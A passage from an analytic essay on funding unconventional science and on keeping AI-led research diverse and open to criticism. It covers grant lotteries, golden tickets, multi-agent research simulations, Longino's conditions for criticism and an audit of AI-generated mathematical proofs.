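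Critics at a Volkswagen Foundation conference in 2022 said that scientific quality must decide which proposals are funded and that lotteries risk being arbitrary. How serious this objection is depends on how well reviewers' scores predict results within the middle group. If scores and eventual value both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of *r* in that group, funding the 10 highest-scoring proposals out of 40 raises their average value by about 1.2*r* standard deviations compared with a lottery. With a correlation of 0.1, the lottery lowers average value by 0.12 standard deviations, a small loss in return for removing favoritism. With a correlation of 0.5, it lowers average value by 0.6, which is too much.

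The evidence on this correlation is mixed. In 2009 a stimulus law let one NIH institute fund 165 grants that its ranking would have rejected. Wang notes that these had about as much citation impact per dollar as 458 grants above the line, with no statistically detectable difference. But Wang's analysis of 10,625 papers rejected by a machine-learning conference suggests that scores do contain information. Wang compared ways of choosing extra papers, up to a tenth as many as the conference had accepted. The rejected papers with the highest average scores later ranked 6.6 percentile points higher in citations than a random selection would have. That probably overstates what a funder would lose by choosing at random, because Wang's random selection included the worst papers as well as the near misses.

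After running a lottery, a funder can measure for itself the correlation between proposals' review scores and their results. Funders normally see results only from the proposals they ranked highest, but a lottery funds both higher- and lower-scoring proposals from the middle group. If scores within that group predict results, the funder should make the group smaller.

### Golden tickets and protected budgets

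A golden ticket lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. It formalizes the kind of backing from one person that Marshall and Warren needed from the editor of *The Lancet*. Unlike a lottery, it could fund the six unconventional proposals among the 50 rejections.

Denmark's Villum Foundation has given reviewers a decisive vote since 2017. According to its *Villum Experiment selection process*, three members of an international panel rate each anonymous proposal, and each member may cast one such vote. The foundation tries to fund every proposal that receives one. Reviewers elsewhere would also have many proposals to rescue. In Swiss data that Wang examined, 22% of unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer who scored them above the funding line.

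But a lone enthusiastic reviewer may be wrong. Wang tested this on the same rejected papers by selecting those whose highest score stood out most from the rest, after adjusting for the average. They did about as well as a random selection, and 7.75 percentile points worse than the papers with the best average scores. This is the best evidence so far against golden tickets, but it is indirect. Wang could trace citations for only 70% of the papers. Average citations are also a poor measure of rare breakthroughs, which the tickets are meant to fund. And a reviewer with only one ticket to use might choose more carefully than one who is just giving a high score.

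Golden tickets, which let their holder overrule a review panel, need a proper experiment. The White House's *Science* (2026) proposes that NIH choose at random which panels get them and then track the novelty and citations of the research those panels fund. NSF has begun a pilot. The choice of holder matters because someone could use a ticket to fund political favorites as easily as neglected ideas. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *New Trump Administration Report Sets the Stage for Further Political Interference* (2026) calls the administration's actions a grave threat to independent science. A ticket is safer with a reviewer who doesn't know the applicant's name and has to publish a reason than with an official who chooses both the field and the winner.

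A set-aside is a share of the budget that a funder reserves for high-risk or unconventional proposals so that they don't compete with safer ones. Existing set-asides are tiny. Franzoni and Veugelers report that NIH's four high-risk programs receive about 0.15% of its budget for outside research and fund about 5% of applicants. At that success rate, reviewers can easily revert to picking the safest of the risky proposals.

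Suppose the funder in the example reserves two of the ten lottery grants for unconventional proposals from the rejected group. The draw now funds 1.2 unconventional proposals on average, and the set-aside funds two more. The drawbacks are that each proposal in the draw has a 20% chance instead of 25%, and someone has to decide what counts as unconventional. The right share depends on the budget and the number of long shots, as the earlier calculation showed. Whatever the share, a separate panel should choose the winners, since the European Research Council's record suggests that instructions to fund ambitious work are not enough. Stating in advance that unspent money can't return to the main budget also helps. An NSF program that let staff fund risky projects without outside review had good results, but its directors spent only a small part of what they were allowed.

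### Long grants that tolerate failure

An unpopular idea may also need more time than a normal grant allows. In 2011 the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants. HHMI funds people instead of projects, demands little reporting and tolerates early failure. Its scientists produced high-impact papers at nearly twice the rate of the NIH group and more often explored new lines of research. They also had more flops, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

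The comparison can't fully separate the effect of freedom from HHMI's skill at picking people. The size of the grants may matter too. According to the White House report, HHMI now gives roughly $10 million over seven years, or about $1.4 million a year, while a standard NIH grant provides about $250,000 a year. Scientists with outstanding records are also not the ones who most need protection. Katalin Karikó, whose grant applications failed and who was demoted, would have been an unlikely choice. The same $10 million could pay 20 such researchers about $70,000 a year for seven years. That might suit ideas that need little equipment, but the HHMI study doesn't show whether grants that small would work.

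Long grants are becoming more common. NSF announced $1.5 billion of funding opportunities in 2026 that encourage awards of up to five years where the science justifies it, alongside quick, short grants for testing new ideas. Funders could sensibly combine the two, using short grants for the first tests of unlikely ideas and long grants for the ideas that pass.

### What changes when AI writes the proposals

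AI makes proposals easier to write, and researchers who enter more of them in a lottery are more likely to win. In the example, a researcher with one proposal in the draw has a 25% chance of a grant. If she uses AI to write four more that also pass the panel, and nobody else does, her chance of at least one grant rises to 74%. If all 40 researchers do this, each again wins an average of 0.25 grants, but the panel has to read 160 more good proposals.

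A funding lottery needs a cap on applications. In 2025 NIH limited each investigator to six a year, after one had submitted more than 40 in a single round. It also stopped accepting applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicants' original work, but this rule will be hard to enforce as AI writing gets harder to detect. For a lottery, one entry per person in each round seems better than NIH's six a year. A company with many AI agents could still name a different employee on every proposal, so the cap should also apply to whoever owns the agents. Proposals from the agents themselves will need similar limits. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes an experimental population of AI researchers in which one small call for proposals drew close to a hundred.

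Funders can also hold the lottery first and review only the applications it selects, so the panel's workload stays the same however many people apply. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (2025) reports that this approach had an estimated 68% lower economic cost than ordinary review, and that the number of funded projects from women rose by 23%. However, an outstanding proposal can lose before anyone has read it, so the approach suits small grants that people can apply for again.

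AI reviewers can make it harder to decide which proposals should enter a partial lottery. The lottery is for a middle group of proposals that are too close to call, which funders usually identify by how much reviewers disagree. If one model scores every proposal, it may give each one nearly the same score on repeated reviews. The middle group would then seem to shrink from 40 proposals to a handful, even though predictions of which research would succeed had not improved. A funder that uses AI reviewers should therefore set the size of the middle group from those reviewers' record of predicting results, or from disagreement among people and differently built models.

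### Computing time, data and independence

In AI-led science, a researcher with an unpopular idea may need computing time and data more than a salary. The US National AI Research Resource pilot, which NSF started in 2024, already offers researchers computing, datasets and access to models. Funders can distribute these resources with the same instruments they use for money, so the twenty grants in the example could be twenty blocks of computing time.

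If an AI company donates credits that work only with its own models, a researcher who doubts those models has to use them to make the case against them. The company may also be able to see the work or withdraw access. A grant that researchers can spend with any supplier avoids most of these problems. Skeptics also need the raw measurements, because they can't check the consensus without them, however much computing time they have. A funder could require projects it supports to open their data to critics on the same terms as to collaborators.

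Funders might also reserve some money for work that doesn't depend on the dominant models. It could pay for people who develop hypotheses without them, or for a model trained on different data. It could also fund instruments and fieldwork on questions that have too little data for AI to be much use, which is close to what Crockett had in mind. Nobody can prove that an applicant never consulted a chatbot, so the rule should cover what a funder can check, such as which model ran the main analysis, where the measurements came from and whether the team recorded its hypothesis before seeing any AI output.

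A drawback of this funding is that it pays people to work slowly, so it should go to fields where nobody can check an answer quickly. Two of the 20 grants would be enough to start with. The dominant AI models shouldn't rank the applicants for those two, since they would probably rank highest the proposals closest to what they would have generated.

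## Building disagreement into AI research systems

Separate funding can keep some research independent of the dominant AI models, but much of AI-led science will probably happen inside systems that a single organization designs. That organization chooses the models, assigns their roles, and decides when they see one another's results and which of their ideas to test. These decisions have to create the variety that ambition, stubbornness and the slow spread of news create among human researchers.

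### Why a thousand copies aren't a thousand researchers

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) gave an early warning that AI-generated research ideas can be repetitive. The system it describes generated 4,000 ideas on each of several topics, but only about 200 of the 4,000, or 5%, were not duplicates. An idea counted as a duplicate if its embedding had a similarity above 0.8 with that of any earlier idea, where 1 means identical.

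More attempts would hardly have helped. Suppose a model picks at random from 200 equally likely ideas. The first 200 attempts produce about 127 different ideas, and the first 1,000 produce about 199. The next 3,000 attempts add roughly one more.

Human reviewers in the same study rated the system's selected ideas as more novel than those of human experts, with average scores of 5.6 and 4.8. So an idea may look original to someone who sees only that idea, even if the system has already produced it twenty times.

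Those were 2024 models, and Bao and colleagues found that reasoning models range more widely. But copies of a newer model can still converge when they share their work. In *Athanor* (2026), four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 spent 104 hours improving a small language model, and nobody told them which methods to use. Within an hour, each had assembled training data covering the same six abilities, and all four began with the same standard technique. They fetched one another's saved models 57 times and finished with about the same score. That score roughly matched that of one of the developer's own releases, so the convergence did no obvious harm on a task where the agents could measure their progress within hours.

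*Fork-and-Flush* (2026) reports that eight separate runs of one agent on the same research task settled into five "idea basins" and stayed there, with lasting gaps between their scores. A laboratory could therefore get some variety from one model by running it several times in isolation, but would be relying on luck to find the best basin.

### A simulated field that takes advice from AI

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates what happens when researchers get advice from the same AI. Each of the 100 research teams in the simulation has a strategy made up of 20 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to use a particular animal model. That allows just over a million strategies. AI can advise on only ten of the choices.

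Each of a strategy's 20 choices contributes a random payoff that depends on that choice and several others, nine in the main results. The strategy's quality is the average of these payoffs, scaled so that the best possible strategy scores 1. Changing one choice can therefore lower the payoffs from several others, and a team can get stuck with a strategy that no single change improves.

In each round, a team has a 10% or 20% chance of looking at its neighbors and copying the best strategy among them. Otherwise it either asks the AI or tries changing one choice in its own area of expertise. It keeps a change only if its strategy improves, but a failed attempt still uses up the round.

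Fazelpour and colleagues compared three kinds of AI advice with no AI. They also varied how separable the problem was, meaning how far the ten choices open to AI could be settled without considering the other ten.

| Advice | What the AI recommends | Separable problem | Tangled problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | All ten AI-accessible choices of the best team | Helps, mainly at low to moderate use | No real help, and harmful with heavy use |
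| Randomized | The same ten choices, from a random team in the top tenth | Helps, even with heavy use | No real help, and harmful with heavy use |
| Personalized | The one change among the ten that would most improve this team's strategy | Helps, though slightly less than randomized advice when the halves are fully separate | Helps |

Uniform advice reduced diversity by 25% on average, with diversity measured as the number of choices on which two teams differed, averaged over all pairs and summed over the run. In separable problems, this loss often came with better strategies, because teams were converging on strategies that worked for everyone.

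One harm of uniform advice was premature convergence. Teams made quick gains by copying the current leader, then settled on its approach before anyone had found a better one. Zollman found a similar effect when scientists share results too freely.

The other was wasted time. Suppose the leading laboratory uses image-analysis method A with mouse cells, while another uses method B with human cells, and each method works well only with its own cells. Under uniform advice, the second laboratory switches to A, gets worse results and switches back, losing a round in which it might have found something new. Randomized advice doesn't solve this, because the second laboratory is just given a different laboratory's unsuitable method.

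Uniform advice was riskier for more skilled communities. It left teams slightly better off in the end if they could explore only five choices themselves, but if they could explore fifteen, early gains often turned into losses. Researchers might therefore be pleased with an AI adviser for the first few years and have no way to know what they would have found without it.

Personalized advice avoided most of the mismatches, and at low rates of use it preserved or slightly increased diversity. It worked better still when teams concentrated their own exploration on the choices that AI couldn't help with. But the simulated adviser has access to each team's complete strategy and the exact effect of every possible change, which real laboratories need experiments to find out. Fazelpour and colleagues also tested an adviser that sometimes made mistakes. It did slightly worse but showed the same patterns.

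The simulated teams can also tell immediately whether advice has helped, so they lose only one round to bad advice. In real research a bad method can look good for years, so uniform advice is probably more dangerous than it is in the model. The model also leaves out careers and prior beliefs, so it can't capture the risk that personalized advice might reinforce a researcher's prejudices. It supports checking whether AI advice fits a laboratory's circumstances, but it provides little evidence about whether a product sold as personalized will fit them.

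A simpler precaution may be to leave some researchers without AI. *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2025) presents an earlier version of the model that includes communities in which only half of the researchers had AI. These mixed communities did best when AI served as a guide to the literature and researchers consulted it often. When AI replaced researchers' own exploration, mixed communities did slightly worse than those in which everyone received personalized advice.

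### Ten thousand agents with jobs and grants

Research City, an experimental population of some ten thousand AI agents built by Asaria and colleagues, has institutions modeled on human science. A few hundred "principal investigators" propose the research, and the other agents carry it out. Mavericks propose risky work, followers extend existing results, and skeptics propose replications and stress tests. A human "mayor" issues calls for proposals and sets the budget but doesn't assign tasks. An investigator can decline a call by writing an argument against doing the work.

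Three AI judges score each proposal separately, one on whether the method supports the claim, one on whether the work is worth its cost, and one on whether it is a bet worth taking. On about 150 proposals, the first two judges gave nearly the same average score, while the third, the boldness judge, scored about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale. Asaria and colleagues think that either bold proposals are scarce or the judge is too harsh. Taking 12 points off every proposal wouldn't change which ones win, so the boldness judge matters only if it ranks proposals differently from the other two.

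The mayor asked the society to improve how language models are trained, without naming a technique. The society converged on "growth", which means building a model from a smaller trained one instead of starting from scratch. One laboratory reported a small gain but couldn't say whether the computing used to train the small model should count. Another laboratory, with no stake in that result, then rebuilt the experiment, counted the small model's training, and reported that growth reached the same quality with about 30% less computing.

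Other laboratories, without exchanging messages, tested whether growth still wins once that cost is included. They did not all agree, which is encouraging, and the mayor has opened another call to settle the question. Skeptics compete for the same credit as everyone else, and they keep their grants whether or not the claim they test holds up.

But nobody has yet compared Research City with other forms of organization using the same amount of computing. A central planner or a crowd of agents with no institutions might have spotted the accounting problem sooner. The society also converged on one topic despite its maverick roles. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) argues that we can't assume that principles from human institutions will work for AI agents, and proposes giving similar populations of agents the same scientific tasks under different rules. This would be much easier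 than experimenting on human science, because researchers can run the same AI society twice.

### Rigorous work with few new ideas

The 900-agent study that Times Higher Education reported on is *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint that Samuel Schmidgall, Rehaan Ahmad and 41 co-authors posted in November 2026. Maier (2026) describes it in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories shared a preprint server and chat rooms. People chose the topics and budgets, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models.

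Two Gemini models compared 202 of the agents' papers with matched human preprints without seeing who had written them. On a 10-point scale, the agents' papers scored 2.0 points higher for rigor and 0.4 lower for novelty. The novelty gap is small, and AI is a weak judge of novelty. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured replication procedure. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from human ones, so the procedure probably mattered more than the number of agents.

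A second comparison, on continual learning (teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones), was less favorable to the agents. Of 166 human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 20% of 125 agent studies. And 76% of the human papers proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing one, compared with 11% of the agent studies. The human papers had all been accepted by major conferences, which favor novelty, while the agents' papers had not been selected this way. This difference in selection explains some of the gap, but probably not all.

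The agents published many negative results. Only 22.6% of their studies supported the main hypothesis, and other agents cited negative results as often as positive ones once both earned the same credit. This suggests that rewards can partly make up for models' reluctance to propose null hypotheses. But 68% of 552 abstracts with null results treated a non-significant result as proof that no effect existed.

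### Which levers work

The easiest way to vary agents is to change their instructions or make their output more random. Singer and Garzino Demo count both as sources of diversity, though weaker ones than changing the model. Bao and colleagues found that telling models to act as particular scientists brought only marginal gains.

Some roles reduce the variety of ideas that groups of AI agents produce. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 10,000 research proposals from such groups in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They measured variety with the Vendi score, an effective number of different ideas, which is 1 if all the proposals are identical and *n* if *n* proposals have nothing in common. Groups of agents playing early-career researchers scored 8.1, while groups playing experts from different fields scored 4.7. Groups with a senior leader converged about as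 strongly as groups with no roles.

The problem was the combination of expertise and hierarchy, because senior characters produced more variety than junior ones when they all spoke as equals. An AI judge still rated the expert groups' proposals somewhat higher for quality, at 8.5 out of 10 compared with 7.9. In a separate test, increasing a group from three agents to seven raised the effective number of ideas only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

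Critics also need data to test their objections against. In the 936-agent study, referees that only read papers caught the flaw in 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. When an agent turned 156 major criticisms into scripts and ran them on the deposited data, 77 of the criticisms overturned the paper's main conclusion. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) describes a protein-design team that gave one agent the separate role of reviewer. This helped but didn't guarantee correct work, because the agents shared assumptions.

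Delaying communication looks more promising than assigning roles. In experiments by Chen, Tong and colleagues, agents' ideas varied most at the start when they wrote them down before seeing anyone else's, and splitting agents into subgroups sustained criticism longer. In the 936-agent study's controlled trials, showing agents one another's scores made them converge on an early leader. Two agents sharing a leaderboard behaved similarly in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), until "diversity budgets" pushed them to explore again.

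Agents should still share results eventually. In Chen and colleagues' work on bad habits in small models, most of the ten teams converged on one type of method partway through, and about a fifth of the final score came from the phase after they converged. A designer could keep agents apart until each has tested its own idea, then let them build on the best ones. This adds little delay if tests take hours. But splitting agents into subgroups seemed to reduce variety for o1-mini, an early reasoning model, though that comparison also changed the characters the agents played. Separating agents therefore needs testing on the model in use.

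Designers can also choose research ideas as a set, rather than separately for each researcher. In *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated several research suggestions for each of 95 AI researchers. Their system then picked one per person, scoring each idea by its fit with the researcher minus a penalty for similarity to ideas already chosen for others. Suppose idea A has a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.9 to a chosen idea, while idea B has a fit of 0.78 and a similarity of 0.5. If the penalty is a tenth of the similarity, A scores 0.71 and B scores 0.73, so the system picks B.

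This modestly lowered the average similarity between each suggestion and its closest match, from 0.66 to 0.61, while keeping 99.9% of the fit, as scored by AI. However, the system can only choose among ideas the model has already generated.

Using different models or training data could add the missing diversity, but there is little evidence that it does. Ideas from different models are somewhat farther apart than ideas from the same model, yet the theories of 25 popular models formed a single cluster. The system in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) starts with six agents built on models from three companies, gives them different research styles, and isolates each new agent for its first 20 time steps. This design is sensible, but even a very good result wouldn't show which part was responsible.

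Training a model on a different body of work is the most expensive option, and perhaps the only one that could bring back an approach that no current model uses. Giving agents different archives to search is cheaper, but they would still share the same training. Most laboratories should start with separate first drafts, hidden scores and selecting ideas as a set. They could then add a second family of models, and consider different training data where a shared mistake could go unnoticed for years.

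### Checking that the diversity is real

A system with many maverick and skeptical agents may still produce many versions of the same idea. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) studies this problem in research code, where agents' edits can keep looking different while the underlying methods become alike.

The most useful check is to compare the full system with one model run many times in isolation, with no roles and the same computing budget, and count the distinct ideas each produces. If the full system doesn't produce more, its roles and committees aren't adding variety. Plotting distinct ideas against total ideas also shows when more copies stop adding new ones.

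Software can do much of the work of counting distinct ideas. In pairwise comparisons, the Vendi score matched experts' judgments of which set of proposals was more diverse 87% of the time. But it counts two proposals with a similarity of 0.8 as about 1.4 ideas, although a person might call them the same, so people should merge the duplicates in a sample.

It also helps to sort ideas by how they are supposed to work. Chen and colleagues labeled each method with a family from the literature and looked at 41 methods at a time. If a share *p* of the methods belongs to each family and there are *m* families, the evenness of the mix is

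−Σ *p* log₂ *p* / log₂ *m*,

which is 1 for an equal split and 0 if one family has everything. With eight families, suppose 34 of the 41 methods belong to one and each of the others has a single method. Every family is still represented, but the evenness is only 0.38.

Agents with varied ideas may still make the same mistakes, which limits how much they add as judges. Researchers can test for this by giving the agents questions with known answers. If two agents are each wrong on 20% of the questions and their mistakes are unrelated, they should both be wrong on the same 4% or so. If they are both wrong on the same 15%, their errors have a correlation of about 0.69, and the second agent is a poor check on the first.

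A designer can also test how easily agents follow a leader by planting a false high score early in a few trial runs and counting how many agents abandon their own approach. If most do, the designer should hide real scores for longer. The designer should then apply the same measures to the ideas the system tests as well as those it proposes, because a varied list of proposals does little good if the judges always choose the same kind to test.

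## Making sure criticism of AI results is heard and answered

An AI research system can include many skeptical agents and still publish a mistake if nobody has to respond to the problems they find. Critics outside the system can also be ignored, and they have less access to it. A mathematician who sees a gap in a company's proof needs somewhere to report it and someone who is obliged to reply.

### Longino's four conditions

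Helen Longino's account of transformative criticism starts from the gap between data and theory. Suppose a hormone and a behavior tend to occur together. This is evidence that the hormone causes the behavior only if we assume that such hormones drive behavior and don't merely result from it. Scientists rarely notice the assumptions they share, so they need critics with other perspectives to point them out.

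Longino set out four conditions for effective criticism in her 1990 book *Science as Social Knowledge*, and restated them in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*:

- **Venues.** The community has recognized public forums for criticizing evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning.
- **Uptake.** The community does more than tolerate dissent. Its beliefs change over time in response to criticism.
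- **Public standards.** Critics can appeal to standards that the community openly accepts, and can criticize those standards too.
- **Equality of intellectual authority.** Consensus comes from argument that includes all relevant perspectives, and not from political or economic power.

In *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, Longino explains that she now calls the last condition "tempered equality," citing her book *The Fate of Knowledge* (2001). It requires a community to include people but doesn't give everyone the same authority on every subject. Under the uptake condition, a community can keep an assumption that critics have shown to lack firm support, provided it doesn't conflict with the data or the community's other commitments, but should hold it with less confidence.

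A community could meet all four conditions and still agree on something false. Longino accepts that the conditions guarantee nothing. She also points out that an assumption everyone shares escapes criticism, and may even look stronger for having survived. She suggests inviting critics from other communities, if any are within reach. That may be hard in a field where everyone uses the same few models.

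Another objection is that Longino seems to require scientists to cultivate every kind of dissent, even the bigoted or dishonest kind. Her public standards partly answer this, because a community only has to consider criticism that bears on its goals, but somebody has to decide which criticism does. Matthew Sample (2023), in *Critical Contextual Empiricism and the Politics of Knowledge*, argues that any such rules also determine who gets excluded, and that Longino's standards rest on a political liberalism she doesn't openly defend. This matters a great deal if an AI company writes the rules for criticizing its own results.

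In *The Third Way*, Kitcher (2002) finds Longino's account fruitful but her pluralism unclear and unmotivated. Pluralism here is the view that several correct accounts of one process may not fit together. But the four conditions don't depend on pluralism, so an editor can use them to find where criticism is getting lost without deciding whether nature has one correct description.

### What would meet the conditions in AI-led science

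A venue for criticism could be a public page attached to each AI result, where outsiders can post objections that the result's owner can't delete. A company's private feedback form wouldn't count, because other researchers can't see what critics send. The page should also accept objections to the choice of research question, which preprint servers may reject as position papers.

To make sure criticism is taken up, the owner could record an outcome and a reason for every substantive objection within, say, 60 days. The correction also has to reach the AI systems that rely on the result. A chatbot may accept a correction in one conversation and repeat the original claim in the next. Researchers could test for this by asking their field's main AI systems about twenty objections that the field accepted last year. If most of the systems still give the old answers, criticism that people have accepted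 has not reached much of the research process.

The standards should specify in advance what would count against a result. "Our model rates this finding highly" is not a public standard, because a critic can't argue with it. Critics must also be able to challenge the standards themselves, as the Fields medalists did when they disputed whether solving a famous problem is the right measure of success in mathematics.

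Tempered equality means that neither people nor AI systems win arguments by default. King argues that scientists shouldn't override a well-validated machine conclusion just because it conflicts with their intuition, and that an AI system shouldn't gain authority from doing well on unrelated benchmarks. A sensible addition would be to count identical objections as one, even if a thousand agents post them.

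Equality also depends on who has the computing power to check results. Mussgnug, Leonelli and Vallor, in *Responsible AI for Research*, connect Longino's call for diverse critics with unequal access to computing power. Even in rich countries, often only the most powerful companies and a handful of prestigious institutions can develop large models. So some of the researchers least influenced by the dominant models are also the least able to test them. A field could meet the equality condition by guaranteeing critics enough computing time to rerun any result they dispute.

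### Whether an AI system can take part in criticism

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as agents that pursue knowledge and shape what others believe. This might suggest that AI systems can join a scientific argument as members of the community.

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, points out that scientists constantly depend on colleagues whose work they can't check. On the usual philosophical view, this requires trust, and trust is possible only toward someone who can be held accountable. An AI system can't be held accountable, and Koskinen thinks nobody else can properly answer for its results if nobody understands how it reaches them.

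Koskinen's critics reply that people can take responsibility for how well they tested a system even if they don't understand how it works. *Of opaque oracles* gives the counterexample of AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Researchers can compare its predictions with shapes that others have measured in the laboratory. The reply seems right for systems with a track record like this, but Koskinen's worry still applies to claims that nobody will be able to check for years.

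*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) argues that language models reliably pass on information that people have already justified, but can't justify it themselves. That description no longer fits models that prove new theorems, because a new proof contains reasons that nobody had written down before. People can examine those reasons whether or not the model understands them.

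An AI system can raise an objection or answer one, and people should judge either on its content, but it can't take on the duty to respond. The categories of review in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) suggest a workable rule. One category is an AI-led analysis that a person has independently checked and adopted as their own. A venue could require this of AI criticism, which would also limit the volume to what people are willing to vouch for. It could exempt objections that anyone can verify quickly, such as a counterexample or a short script that shows the error.

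### Who can credibly challenge an AI consensus

If most AI systems in a field agree on a claim, a critic needs evidence that doesn't come from those systems. Four kinds of critic might have such evidence.

| Critic | Main strength | Dependence on the systems criticized |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists with proof checkers | The software applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so an unknown critic can win the argument | AI often writes the formal proof, and a person must still confirm that it proves what the paper claims |
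| Experimenters with their own data | They can show that a prediction fails even if every model agrees with it | They may use AI to choose experiments or analyze the results |
| Rival AI systems | They can read a whole literature and rerun many analyses within days | They may share training data and mistakes, and their owners have commercial interests |
| Company insiders | They can run unreleased models and see failed attempts | Their employer controls their jobs, their access and often what they may publish |

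Experimenters are probably the most credible critics outside mathematics, especially if they record their predictions before consulting an AI. But they are slow. Rival AI systems are much faster, though a lack of objections from them is weak evidence that a result is right, since models rarely generate the hypothesis that an accepted effect doesn't exist unless prompted. A rival system's owner may also prefer not to publish an objection that applies equally to its own model.

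Insiders are often the best-informed critics but the least able to prove their claims in public, so they are most useful when working with an outsider who can check those claims. For example, an insider might report that a model tends to fail on a certain type of argument, and a specialist could then look for that failure in the published proofs. Critics can also combine what they know through jointly designed tests and paid fault-finding.

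### An audit of ten AI proofs

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science. OpenAI says an internal model produced the arguments and people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. The model then wrote the results in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The Lean proofs of the principal results have no missing steps, so those results are proved as they are stated in Lean.

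That still left plenty for critics to do. They have to check that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the manuscript and that people can follow the written argument. They also have to judge how new the work is, which a proof checker cannot do. The reviewers found no error in the chapter about a quantity called the permanent, but they asked OpenAI to distinguish more clearly between a new result and a new method, because some of the main tools were already established.

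Sienicki and Sienicki examined 18 assessments that existed by August 27, one to three for each chapter. They found no confirmed substantive error in any main result.

One assessment had reported an error in Chapter 6, on a problem in quantum information. A condition in the proof concerned the average probability of failure, which the manuscript marked with a bar over a symbol. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the formula seemed to concern the probability of success. The objection was plausible for the altered formula, but OpenAI had never written that formula. The critics checked the typeset page, withdrew the objection and recorded why. Such mistakes will probably become more common as more people use similar software to give papers to AI reviewers. A venue could prevent many of them by asking critics to check any disputed formula against the original page.

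The two assessments of Chapter 8, on a conjecture about the volume of certain shapes, disagreed. One recommended minor revision, while the other recommended major revision because several analytic steps were too compressed for a reader to verify independently. Sienicki and Sienicki class the written proof as incompletely verified and refuse to average the two recommendations. That seems right, because an average would have hidden which steps need work. This criticism had a venue, but the audit records no reply from OpenAI to the request for a fuller argument.

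Later research supported some results more strongly than another review could have. One of the ten results concerns how hard it is to find the point in a regular grid closest to a given target. OpenAI's model proved that, under a standard assumption, no efficient method can always find a point within *n*^(1/400) times the shortest distance, where *n* is the number of dimensions. A follow-up raised that factor to almost *n*^(1/8). With a million dimensions, the two factors are about 1.04 and 5.6. A method that guaranteed the smaller factor would also guarantee the larger one, so the later theorem implies the earlier one if both use the same definitions and assumptions.

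Other follow-ups give less support than they seem to. Another mathematician, working independently of OpenAI's project, refuted a conjecture that Chapter 4 also refutes, but with a single pair of examples, whereas OpenAI's theorem supplies infinitely many. That mathematician also disclosed help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

A clean review is more reassuring when the reviewer is more likely to find an error if there is one. Suppose a written proof has a 10% chance of containing a serious error, and each reviewer would catch half of such errors. One clean review reduces the chance to about 5%, and three independent ones reduce it to about 1.4%. If the three reviewers used the same AI assistant and missed the same errors, the chance would stay near 5%. Sienicki and Sienicki say that 18 documents don't mean 18 independent reviewers, and that they organized the project and wrote part of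 the record. Nobody has measured how often the project's reviewers catch errors. A future audit could do this by slipping a few deliberately flawed proofs in among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's October release was much larger, with 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, and that a result took, on average, computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking time. Many of the proofs had Lean versions, but not all. OpenAI said some of the others could have problems, which it would fix quickly.

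OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on the same construction. OpenAI keeps a public change log of withdrawals and revisions, and earlier versions of the manuscripts stay online. By Longino's conditions this is a good start, since anyone can see what changed.

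Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, but this counts only the errors found within a day, so it isn't an error rate. Finding the rest will take much longer. Critics produced 18 assessments of the ten August results in 26 days. At the same pace and depth, assessing 372 families would take them more than two and a half years. They should therefore start with results that have no Lean proof and that other papers already rely on.

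Critics also couldn't run the model. This matters less in mathematics than in other fields, because a proof is valid or invalid whatever produced it, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge how far to trust an unchecked proof. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, roughly eleven for every family of results it published. The unchecked proofs deserve some confidence if the model usually reported that it had no proof for the other problems, but much less if it often produced convincing false proofs that OpenAI had to filter out.

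A week before the release, a group of mathematicians who advise AI companies issued guidelines asking companies to stop testing hard mathematical problems on private models and to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. They warned that private models risk creating "a two-tier system" in which companies advance faster than the rest of the field. A company that won't release a model could still publish its failed attempts and run prompts that critics send. Critics would then have to trust the company to report the outputs honestly, so an outside observer should watch some of the runs.

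In an experimental science, a closed model would be a much bigger obstacle. If the model chose which measurements to discard, a critic who can't rerun it may never learn how much the conclusion depends on that choice. A journal in such a field could reasonably refuse to treat a finding as established until outsiders have rerun the analysis or reached the same result with their own data.

### Rules for journals run by AI agents

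These episodes relied on volunteers for criticism and on a company to correct its own record. Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam proposes more formal rules in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, three of which deal directly with criticism.

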